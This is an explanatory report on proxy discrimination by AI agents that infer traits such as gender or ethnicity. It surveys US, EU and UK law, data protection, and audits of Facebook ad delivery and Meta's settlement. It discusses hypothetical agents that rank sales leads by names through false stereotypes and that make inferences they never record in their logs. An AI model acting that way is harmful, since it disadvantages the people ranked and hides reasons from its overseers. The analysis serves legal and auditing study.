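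Lenders have dealt with this gap for years. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes how they sort the variables in their models into green, yellow and red lists, often by a mixture of judgement and improvised statistics, without precise guidance from regulators. Lenders accept credit scores as legitimate, although the scores differ between demographic groups. The length of a credit history is more problematic because it may be a proxy for age. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, proposes adjusting such variables instead of deleting them. The legal basis for the lists remains uncertain, and a business that buys a general-purpose agent has no such list.

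People who want less attention to race also worry about proxies. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, notes that this concern cuts across political views on affirmative action. After the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, critics began to ask whether universities were covertly continuing the practice through neutral-looking criteria, such as an applicant's high school. In July 2025 the US Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against using criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting as substitutes for race or sex. An agent that favours graduates of historically Black colleges, as some models did in Karvonen and Marks's interview experiment, could therefore attract attention from either side of the affirmative action debate.

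### Proving a disparate impact, and excusing it

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. According to the Federalist Society's summary, one reason was that such claims can counteract unconscious prejudice and disguised discrimination, which are harder to uncover than open discrimination. Silent inference by a model fits that description fairly well. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that *Griggs* had misread Title VII.

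The majority held that a racial disparity isn't enough on its own, and that the claimant must show a "robust" causal connection between a particular policy and the disparity. Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that this requirement has made such claims hard to establish, and that courts applying it ignore the history behind segregation.

A claimant must first identify the policy or practice that caused the harm. This is harder with an agent than with a fixed rule such as "diploma required", because an agent may weigh the same applicant's data differently on two runs. If nobody can separate the parts of an employer's decision process for analysis, Title VII lets the claimant challenge the process as a whole, so "using this agent to rank applicants" could count as the practice.

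Small samples also make a disparity hard to prove. Suppose 10 of 200 applicants have Arabic names and the agent picks 20. If it picked at random, there would be a 34% chance that it picked none of the ten. Nobody could win a case on one such ranking, but a vendor whose agent has ranked a million applicants would have more than enough data to test for a disparity.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) reports a common complaint that the "business necessity" defence now covers almost anything that furthers a company's goals. A model fitted to past results will nearly always qualify, because it uses only variables that correlate with the outcome, and some courts may accept the correlation as proof that the variables are relevant. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, whom Tschantz surveys, would require the employer to explain why the model's scores relate to the job, and would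 otherwise presume that the model is using the protected trait. This seems a fair demand when an agent has ranked people by reading their names, because no past results support the ranking and the agent's own explanation may leave out what affected the scores.

### The European and British tests

European law calls disparate treatment direct discrimination and, unlike American law, does not require intent. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, whereas indirect discrimination can, so whether a business can justify using a proxy depends largely on which category the proxy falls into.

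The EU test is whether the criterion is "inextricably linked" to the trait. The standard example is pregnancy, which is linked in this way to sex. Another is marriage, which is linked to sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. British judges require "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait, though not everyone with the trait has to be disadvantaged.

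The leading British case concerns a swimming pool in Eastleigh that gave free entry to people of state pension age. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay while a woman of the same age got in free. The council only wanted to help pensioners, and most men paid the same as most women, but the policy was still direct discrimination because only men aged 60 to 64 lost out. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) observes that removing a trait from a model will not avoid liability in the UK if the model still has an exact proxy for it.

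The EU court has been less strict, and not very consistent. It found that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a belief. A ban on only large signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues note that someone might also wear a large sign for political reasons, so the ban would not have been direct discrimination under the British test. But the court refused to treat country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin in a case about a Danish lender that wanted extra identity documents from a customer born outside the EU and its partner countries.

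Weerts and colleagues draw a two-part test from these cases. The proxy must have the *capacity* to stand for the trait, and the model must *use* it in a way that leaves the person worse off. They argue that courts assess capacity by looking for a deterministic link, usually by asking whether the criterion would apply to the person but for the trait. In a well-known American census dataset, 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men. A court would almost certainly accept this link because "husband" means a married man. All 23 people from Laos in the same data were of Asian or Pacific Islander race, but that could be chance, and the Danish case suggests that a court would reject the link even if it isn't.

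A proxy counts as used only if it had a significant influence on the decision, though it needn't be the main reason. A background connection isn't enough. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employee of a women-only gym who is dismissed for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She would never have been in the room if she weren't a woman, but her employer dismisses her because of the theft.

Several harmless-looking facts can together act as a proxy. A school that once admitted only boys may now have many female graduates, but "went to this school and is over 50" could still describe only men. An agent that has a person's name, postcode, job title and purchase history can combine them in many ways, and it is unclear how complicated a combination a court would recognise as a proxy.

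### Three ways to rank the leads

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious", and scholars disagree about its substance as well as its wording. Tschantz finds a cluster of related concerns rather than a single correct definition. The weakest concern is that a factor *could* reveal the trait. A stronger one is that the model uses the factor, and a still stronger one is that the model uses it *because* it reveals the trait.

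Prince and Schwarcz take a narrower view, in which a proxy must be useful to the business because it indicates the protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access for African Americans to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. They would call this proxy discrimination by genetic risk, because membership predicts claims only by indicating who is likely to carry the variants. It would probably not be proxy discrimination by race, even though it disproportionately harms Black applicants, because race isn't what makes membership useful for predicting claims.

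Now take three versions of the lead ranking, each of which puts men lower on average.

1. **Names that work.** As in the earlier sales example, women buy more often and no other column explains why, so a script fitted to past sales favours mostly female first names.
2. **Names that don't work.** Men and women buy equally often. The agent reads the rows itself and moves Claire up and James down, because its training text associates ordering office supplies with women.
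3. **Job titles.** As in the earlier variant with office managers, most of whom are women, job title explains the gap. The agent ranks by it and ignores names.

| Test | Names that work | Names that don't work | Job titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the factor reveal gender? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Does the agent use it because it reveals gender? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it useful to the business for that reason? (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | No | No |
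| UK exact correspondence | No, since a woman called James loses out too | No, for the same reason | No |
| EU inextricable link | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Disparate impact, where the law covers the task | Yes, with a possible defence | Yes, with hardly any defence | Yes, with a good defence |

Prince and Schwarcz's definition doesn't cover the false stereotype in the second column, because a false stereotype doesn't improve any prediction. Yet this ranking by name is less excusable than the other, because men lose out and the company gains nothing. It may also be more likely when a language model ranks people by reading about them. For such agents, the broader question of why the agent uses a factor seems a better guide than whether using it benefits the company.

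Under European law, it is arguable whether a first name is inextricably linked to sex. The but-for test suggests that it is, since almost no one called Claire would have that name if she were not female. But the ranking also affects people called Robin, whose name doesn't reveal their sex, and courts have never had to decide how to treat a criterion that is a perfect proxy for some people and useless for others. The argument is weaker for ethnicity, because a court that won't infer ethnic origin from a birthplace is unlikely to find that the name Fatima is inextricably linked to ethnicity.

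A factor may be lawful even if it meets every technical test for a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by the factor's association with the trait and its influence on the result, and leaves it to people to judge whether a particular use is acceptable.

### What does intent mean when nobody chose the proxy?

In the old American cases on proxies, someone chose the proxy deliberately. Banks that "redlined" Black neighbourhoods chose those areas because of who lived there. In the lead ranking, the company wanted sales and the developer wanted a helpful model, and neither had James in mind.

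Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI can't intend to discriminate independently of a human, so without human intent only a disparate impact claim remains. Tschantz sees no philosophical bar to saying that a model intends something, so the intention could belong to the decision-maker, the learning algorithm or the finished model. This idea is less strange when applied to an agent. If the agent's notes contain the line "put women first, they order the furniture", that line is a reason for the ranking in the ordinary sense of the word. It's much less clear that an American court would attribute the reason to the company.

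Knowing about a discriminatory effect may not be enough to show intent either. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a legislature intends a discriminatory effect only if it acts because of that effect, and not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have used its definition of intent in other kinds of cases. Under that definition, an employer might not intend to discriminate even if it learns from an audit that its agent marks down Black applicants and keeps the agent because it saves money. A jury could still infer intent from the decision to keep using the agent.

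There is still a case for calling it direct discrimination. If a manager who ranked applicants by their names would be liable, the company shouldn't escape liability by giving the same file to software. *Manhart* and the swimming-pool case both show that good motives are no defence when the criterion itself is discriminatory. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that subconscious motives count, so a person can discriminate without knowing it. A model that infers an applicant's ethnicity looks much like an interviewer with an unconscious bias if the inference affects the score but doesn't appear in the output. It is perhaps more like that interviewer than like a fixed rule about pension age. In the UK, someone mistaken for a member of a group can also claim, so Andrea Rossi, whom the agent marked down as a woman, would not lose a claim because he is a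 man.

Weerts and colleagues are cautious about relying on unconscious bias cases, because judges decide them by intuition, on the facts, and have never set out a test that anyone could apply to a machine. Karvonen and Marks closed most of a hiring gap by suppressing a model's internal estimate of race. Experiments like this may provide the right kind of evidence, but a claimant would need access to the model to run them.

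If the use of a proxy is treated as indirect discrimination, the claimant can show the outcome without examining how the model works, and the company then has to justify it. This also allows a sensible answer in hard cases. Weerts and colleagues mention a ride-hailing firm whose face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, but which may have no other practical way to protect passengers. Under direct discrimination, the company would have no opportunity to justify the outcome, so one that tested its agent thoroughly and missed a half-point gap would be in the same position as one that never tested.

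If a claimant can show no human motive and has too few cases for statistics, the claim may fail as both disparate treatment and disparate impact, even though the claimant's name changed the decision. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that current disparate-impact law can deal with proxy discrimination by AI, because companies will easily show a business purpose. They suggest new rules, such as allowing decisions to use only factors on an approved list. Such a list would be hard to apply to an agent reading free text, where every word is a potential factor.

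The legal category depends on what the agent did. Using a gender column to compute a score is direct discrimination on any sensible reading. In the United States it would at least resemble the practice in *Manhart*, although the company could still argue that it never adopted the criterion. The category is harder to determine if the agent infers gender without recording it. In that case, disparate impact is the only realistic claim in the United States, while a claimant in the UK or the EU could reasonably plead both direct and indirect discrimination and let the court decide which applies.

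### Can it be unlawful just to infer a trait?

Discrimination law generally applies only once someone is worse off. The UK has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic, so an agent that privately assumes Rossi is a woman and writes a polite letter has not discriminated against anyone. American credit rules come closest to an exception, because they restrict what a lender may ask about an applicant's race or sex.

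European data protection law applies earlier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a business contact, even if that information is an opinion or a guess. "Probably female, about 50" in a customer record is personal data even if it is wrong. The company needs a lawful basis for holding it, must not collect more than the purpose requires, and has to correct it if Rossi objects.

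The GDPR protects data about race more strictly than data about gender or age. Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, including data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, without a specific exception such as explicit consent. Gender and age aren't on the list, so a guessed "Ms" in a record raises the ordinary question of whether the task needed it, as in the French railway case. Recording a guess of "South Asian" requires an Article 9 exception, which a sales team will rarely have.

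The Court of Justice reads "revealing" broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so Article 9 covered the name. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it added that the ban applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. The point about intent matters a great deal for unprompted inferences, because the company did not request them.

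Under the UK ICO's guidance, whether an inference is special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. A surname that suggests an ethnic group is ordinary data until someone uses it to pick out members of that group, for instance to send them targeted marketing. Without such a limit, every list of names would be special category data, and no business could keep an address book. A note of someone's supposed ethnicity in the agent's memory is special category data. Nobody has settled whether a pattern of activations inside the network also counts if no one reads it and the agent never writes it down.

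The GDPR separately restricts decisions made without human involvement when they have legal or similarly significant effects, and restricts them further if they rely on special category data. Rejecting a job applicant would have such an effect, but failing to send someone a furniture catalogue almost certainly would not. The UK loosened the general restriction in 2025 but kept the tighter one for special categories, so the legal difference between inferring gender and inferring race is larger there.

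The United States has no equivalent general federal law, but California's privacy act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer.

### Who is liable, and which rules apply now?

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing US federal agencies to stop prioritising the enforcement of disparate-impact rules and to begin repealing some of them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its staff to close their pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

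An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and *Inclusive Communities* still governs housing, so individuals can sue even if the government won't. According to Tschantz, the EEOC's policy was to sue only if the final result of the selection process showed a disparity, while a private claimant could challenge a single step. But individuals seldom have the money or data to investigate an algorithm themselves.

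Some states have gone the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. This definition covers much weaker links than the one between grey hair and age, which is itself weaker than the link in the British swimming pool case. The regulations also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence, which gives companies a reason to test. In December 2025, another executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

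*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for hiring discrimination as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a business to which they had delegated part of their hiring. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint didn't show that Workday meant to discriminate. In May 2025 the court let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

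If the theory holds, a vendor that only sells a tool is in a different position from one whose product takes over the screening. A vendor whose agent reads applications and rejects people seems to be the second kind. The developer of the underlying language model is further removed from the screening, and *Mobley* doesn't address the developer's liability. The employer stays liable in either case.

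The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks and check their data for bias, and requires deployers to arrange human oversight and keep logs. The high-risk list includes screening job applicants, targeting job advertisements and assessing a person's credit, but not ranking furniture buyers. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer race from biometric data such as a face. The ban doesn't cover the agent's usual cues, such as names, because they aren't biometric data.

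The Act originally set the duties on hiring and credit systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Colorado also passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then delayed its start. A deployer should check the current date before planning around either law. Neither delay affects the older rules on discrimination and data protection, which already apply to whatever an agent does.

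## What have audits of advertising delivery found?

Audits of Facebook have repeatedly found that ads with neutral targeting reach audiences that differ sharply by gender and race. In the most extreme cases in one study, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, although the advertiser had chosen the same targeting for both. Ad delivery is the best-documented commercial case of software treating groups differently without being instructed to. But ad systems are not language model agents, and the audits measure who saw an ad, which is weak evidence of what the software inferred.

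The advertiser first sets who may see an ad (targeting), and the platform then picks which of those people do see it (delivery). The age range of 25 to 44 in the furniture company's campaign is a targeting choice. The audits concern delivery, so they matter even for an agent that leaves every demographic field open.

### How an auction divides an audience

Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the advertisers whose audience includes that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

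Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Leaving aside the quality score, if the furniture company bids $2 per click and the platform predicts a 1.5% chance that Claire will click and a 1% chance that James will, the ad is worth 3 cents for Claire and 2 cents for James. If the best rival ad is worth 2.5 cents for each of them, Claire sees the furniture ad and James doesn't, because their predicted chances of clicking differ by half a percentage point.

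This calculation doesn't need data on gender or race, because it draws on the past behaviour of the user and of similar users, which can act as a proxy. The platform may also use the traits more directly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the government alleged that Facebook's owner, Meta, fed information related to sex and race into its delivery system. An outside auditor usually can't tell whether a platform is relying on proxies or using the traits more directly, because the audience can look the same either way.

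Competition between advertisers can skew an ad's delivery even if everyone is equally interested in it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses those auctions. An advertiser that sets a low budget only to save money can therefore end up showing its ad mostly to men.

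The ad's content had a much larger effect. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% male on average, while the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% female. Most of this difference came from the photograph. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two photographs about six and a half hours into a run, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at about the same rates as before.

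The researchers then made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US adults, the masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58% male and the feminine ones about 44%. The gender split for the invisible versions did not differ significantly from that for the visible ones. Users can't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images itself.

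### An audit, step by step

A lopsided audience doesn't prove much by itself. More women may have been online that day, or rival advertisers may have bid more for men. Running two ads at the same time is the only known way to separate the platform's role from these other causes, according to Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. The same three researchers had used it the year before to test college ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, proceeded as follows:

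1. **Choose a pair of ads.** The two should offer much the same thing but have different associations. One pair was Strayer University, a for-profit college where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, a public one where 7% are. Both admit nearly everyone who applies and offer online degrees.
2. **Build the audience.** Facebook doesn't report the race of the people it reaches, but North Carolina's voter file records race. The researchers picked 15,000 Black voters from one group of regions, including Raleigh, and 15,000 White voters from another, including Charlotte. They uploaded the list so that Facebook could match it to accounts.
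3. **Run both ads together.** Each ad had the same audience, the same 24 hours and the same $50 budget.
4. **Read race from location.** Facebook reports how many people saw an ad in each region. Someone in Raleigh should come from the Black half of the list, and someone in Charlotte from the White half. The researchers ignored views from anywhere else.
5. **Swap the regions and repeat.** Otherwise a local preference for one college could look like a racial difference.
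6. **Test the difference.** The researchers compared the share of Black people among those who saw each ad.

The test statistic is:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the Black shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and s is the Black share of the two audiences combined. A Z above 1.64 is significant at the 95% level if the auditor predicted which ad would reach more Black people.

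In one comparison, the audience was 52% Black for DeVry University's ad and 44% Black for Colorado State's. If each ad had reached 2,000 people, Z would be 0.08 / 0.0158, or about 5.1, far more than chance would explain. If each had reached only 100 people, Z would be about 1.1, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

The test compares the racial makeup of the two ads' audiences. If both are 60% Black, it finds no skew, because that share could reflect fewer White people being online. The test therefore can't detect a bias that affects both ads equally, such as a platform showing every college ad to too few Black users.

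### Job ads

Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different photographs. Ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was as much as 75% Black, and ads for lumber jobs reached one that was as much as 72% White. The audiences for their housing ads ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the property, and showed little skew by gender.

Lumber and supermarket jobs may require different skills. If more men than women are qualified for one of them, Facebook could say it was sending each ad to the people most qualified, which American employment law may allow. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this objection by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women.

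| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, 2% of drivers | Instacart, over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, 19% of all employees | Netflix, 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | A car dealer, in an industry with 17.9% | A jeweller, in an industry with 62% |

The ads on Facebook reached audiences with significantly different gender mixes in all nine runs, three for each pair, and the difference always matched the existing workforce. The audience for the Domino's ad, for example, had a larger share of men than the audience for the Instacart ad. Eight of the nine runs on LinkedIn showed no significant difference, and the ninth was barely significant. The LinkedIn test was weaker, partly because the site hid the location of roughly a third or more of the viewers in the runs for which Imana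 and colleagues reported this figure. Still, the contrast suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without large gender gaps.

The researchers had set these ads to reach people likely to apply. When they set them to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of nine runs. The advertiser's goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

The pairs control for qualifications but not for interest. Women may click on Instacart ads more often because they know other women who work there. A platform that follows such differences is working as designed, but it also repeats the existing division of labour. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites earlier work showing that if groups really engage at different rates, equal delivery makes ads less effective even when the predictions are perfectly accurate. An audit can't settle whether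 the platform should accept that loss, because that is a question about values.

### College ads

In the education audit, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the difference was significant in five. These ads used neutral pictures, such as a campus or a logo. Imana and colleagues then used realistic ads based on the colleges' own, with a Black student's face for the for-profit college and a White student's face for the public one. The gap grew and was significant for all three pairs of colleges. In runs for Strayer and Colorado State, for example, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

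The concern with these college ads is that Black users see too many ads for schools whose students tend to earn less and default on their loans more often, whereas the concern with job ads is that people miss an opportunity. The researchers also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, including DeVry. All three ads reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three. An auditor therefore needs to know what an ad offers before deciding which group the skew harms.

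### The settlement and the 10% limit

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to change how it delivers housing ads. Meta announced the resulting Variance Reduction System (VRS) in January 2023 in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

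While an ad is running, the VRS compares the gender and race makeup of the people who have seen it with that of the people eligible to see it. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race with BISG. The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives only overall measurements of race and gender and a numerical summary of each potential viewer.

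The settlement measures the remaining gap with this formula:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum covers every group. For gender the groups are men and women, and for race they are African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else. Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 62% of an ad's impressions (single showings to one person) go to men and 38% to women. The variance is ½ × (12% + 12%) = 12%, above the 10% limit. To close the gap, 12% of the impressions would have to go to women instead of men. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those impressions twice.

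The eligible share is also a share of impressions, because it counts all the ads that eligible people saw over the previous 30 days. If women make up half of the users but spend less time on Facebook and see 45% of the ads, their eligible share is 45%.

An individual ad may exceed the limit. A U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court (2023) gives the share of housing ads that had to stay within it by the end of 2023.

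| Variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

So the ad with a 12% gender variance could be one of the 8.3% of larger ads that Meta was allowed to leave above the limit.

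The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance reports. It had only aggregate figures for the reporting period and created a synthetic dataset to supplement them. It ran no test ads.

### What did independent testing find?

The first independent test of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) found that it reduces racial skew in ads labelled as housing, but has drawbacks for advertisers and users. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing to turn the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules.

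In all 18 pairs that tested race, racial variance fell from above 10% without the VRS to below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Gender variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was much less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the VRS on. This tends to make those ads look close to the target. But the change is also clear in the raw results, where the audience for the hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the VRS and about 43–44% with it.

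When the researchers labelled the same ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. Meta's voluntary extension therefore did much less than the version the settlement required.

The VRS ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. A smaller gap between two groups is a poor result if it comes from showing the ad to fewer people in each.

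Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets. Because the formula counts impressions rather than people, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a gender variance of zero. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta used it.

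The agreed term of the settlement ended on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet these targets.

### Splitting the budget

A simpler way to balance an audience is to run a separate campaign for each group. Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the large majority of 36 comparisons with the VRS, this reached more people in every group they measured, at a lower cost per person. Separate campaigns don't guarantee equal audiences, because $5 may buy more views in one group than in another. But the comparisons show that skew can be reduced without shrinking the audience as much as the VRS did.

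Most advertisers can't do this by race, because they don't know the race of their audience. Even gender is difficult when the platform doesn't know it. Google's labels are male, female and unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group directly. If an agency replaced its campaign with one for men and one for women, everyone labeled unknown would stop seeing the ad. These people are more likely to be poor or non-binary, according to research that Corpus and Koenecke cite.

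Researchers worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its ads had gone disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. In early 2025, the researchers tried a split that used the male and female labels but also aimed to include users whose gender was unknown. It reduced the skew and cost less than more detailed demographic targeting. They describe it as a compromise between paying more for precise targeting and ignoring demographics.

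Splitting a budget between demographic groups requires information that a company might not want an agent to infer. If the furniture company asked for equal numbers of men and women, the agent would have a legitimate reason to use gender labels in the campaign, but not to add a gender column to the lead file.

Another option, which Ebadolahi (2025) recommends in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, is to ask people which ads for economic opportunities they want to see, so that platforms rely less on their own predictions of relevance. A woman who wants to drive lorries could then ask to see ads for those jobs, regardless of which ads other women have clicked on.

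### Complaints and rulings

Because Meta settled, no court ruled on whether its delivery system broke the law. A second federal case based on disparate impact looks unlikely while the 2025 executive order against such enforcement remains in force, so most of the pressure in the United States now comes from private lawsuits.

In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman complained that she had missed insurance ads because of her age and sex. A California appeals court let her claim proceed and rejected Facebook's argument that federal law protected it as a mere host of other people's content. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over its delivery of for-profit college ads to Black users. Later that year, the trial court let the case proceed. Neither court found that Meta had discriminated.

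The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in several countries without targeting either sex, and Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and the ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, found indirect sex discrimination in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would change. Neither finding is legally binding, but a claimant could cite them in court.

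In these European cases, the complainants could show what happened without showing how the algorithm worked, as the law on indirect discrimination allows.

### What carries over to agents?

Audits of ad delivery show that an auditor can measure unequal outcomes without proving that the software inferred a trait or that anyone meant to discriminate. The furniture company could count how many letters the agent sends to men and to women, regardless of the agent's stated reasons. But a gap alone wouldn't show that gender caused it, since more of the women than the men on the list might be office managers, for example.

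An auditor has more records to examine for an agent than for Meta's ad delivery. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how much it bids for each user or how its Variance Reduction System (VRS) changes those bids. An agent's logs can include its script, notes and campaign settings, so the company using the agent could find a gender column in minutes. The logs still wouldn't show an inference that the agent made but didn't write down.

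The company has far less data, though. Suppose its 200 leads are 100 women and 100 men, and the agent writes to 13 of the women and 7 of the men. Women are almost twice as likely to get a letter, but Z is about 1.4, below the 1.64 threshold. A vendor that pooled ten files of this size with the same pattern would get a Z of about 4.5.

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to language model agents. Facebook optimises its predictions on the behaviour of an enormous number of users, while an agent that ranks leads by reading them has no such feedback. We can infer almost nothing about how far Fatima would fall in the agent's ranking from the 90% male audience for lumber job ads.

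The audits apply most directly when the agent sets up an ad campaign, because its choices then affect how the platform delivers the ad. If it illustrates the ad with a picture of "Sarah, 34", Facebook may show the ad mostly to women even though the campaign isn't restricted by gender. A small budget may shift the audience towards men, and optimizing for clicks instead of reach may widen the gap between groups. No protected trait appears in these settings, so someone reading the agent's logs could easily approve them all.

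Meta's rules wouldn't prevent this, because office furniture isn't in the housing, job or financial categories. For ads in those categories, Meta generally fixes the age range at 18 to 65 and over and sets gender to "all", according to its *Ads and Commerce* documentation, so an agent advertising a job couldn't enter 25 to 44.

The instruction to find more people like the top 20 leads adds another risk, because platforms offer tools that look for users similar to those on a customer list. If the agent's top 20 are mostly women because of an assumption it never wrote down, such a tool could apply that preference to thousands of people who were not in the file.

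## When does such a default count as misalignment?

A default counts as misalignment if the agent keeps to it even when it has the relevant facts, and if the deployer either wouldn't want it or has no right to authorise it. A wrong guess or an unrequested choice isn't enough by itself. In AI research, misalignment usually means that a system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. With demographic inference, it is unclear whose intentions should count, which is a separate question from whether the evidence supports the inference. The deployer gives the instructions, but the model's developer also has rules, the law limits them both, and the people in the file may have views about what an agent assumes about them.

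### What the deployer wants

An agent can't write a letter without making some choices that its instructions don't spell out, so a choice isn't misaligned just because nobody asked for it. A better test is whether the deployer would endorse the choice on seeing it. The furniture company didn't ask for "Ms Rossi" or for a particular subject line. It would strike out "Ms Rossi" at once, but would probably be happy with a sensible subject line.

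This test is unreliable when the deployer gains at someone else's expense. In the earlier sales example, writing only to women raised sales, and a manager who knew only that might well approve. The same manager might object after talking to a lawyer, so the result also depends on how much the deployer knows. A deployer also cannot waive a rule that exists to protect other people.

### What the developer's rules require

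OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's published rules, as its formal framework for model behaviour. Every rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule, but a user or a business can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction. Guidelines have the least authority, and context can override them without an explicit instruction.

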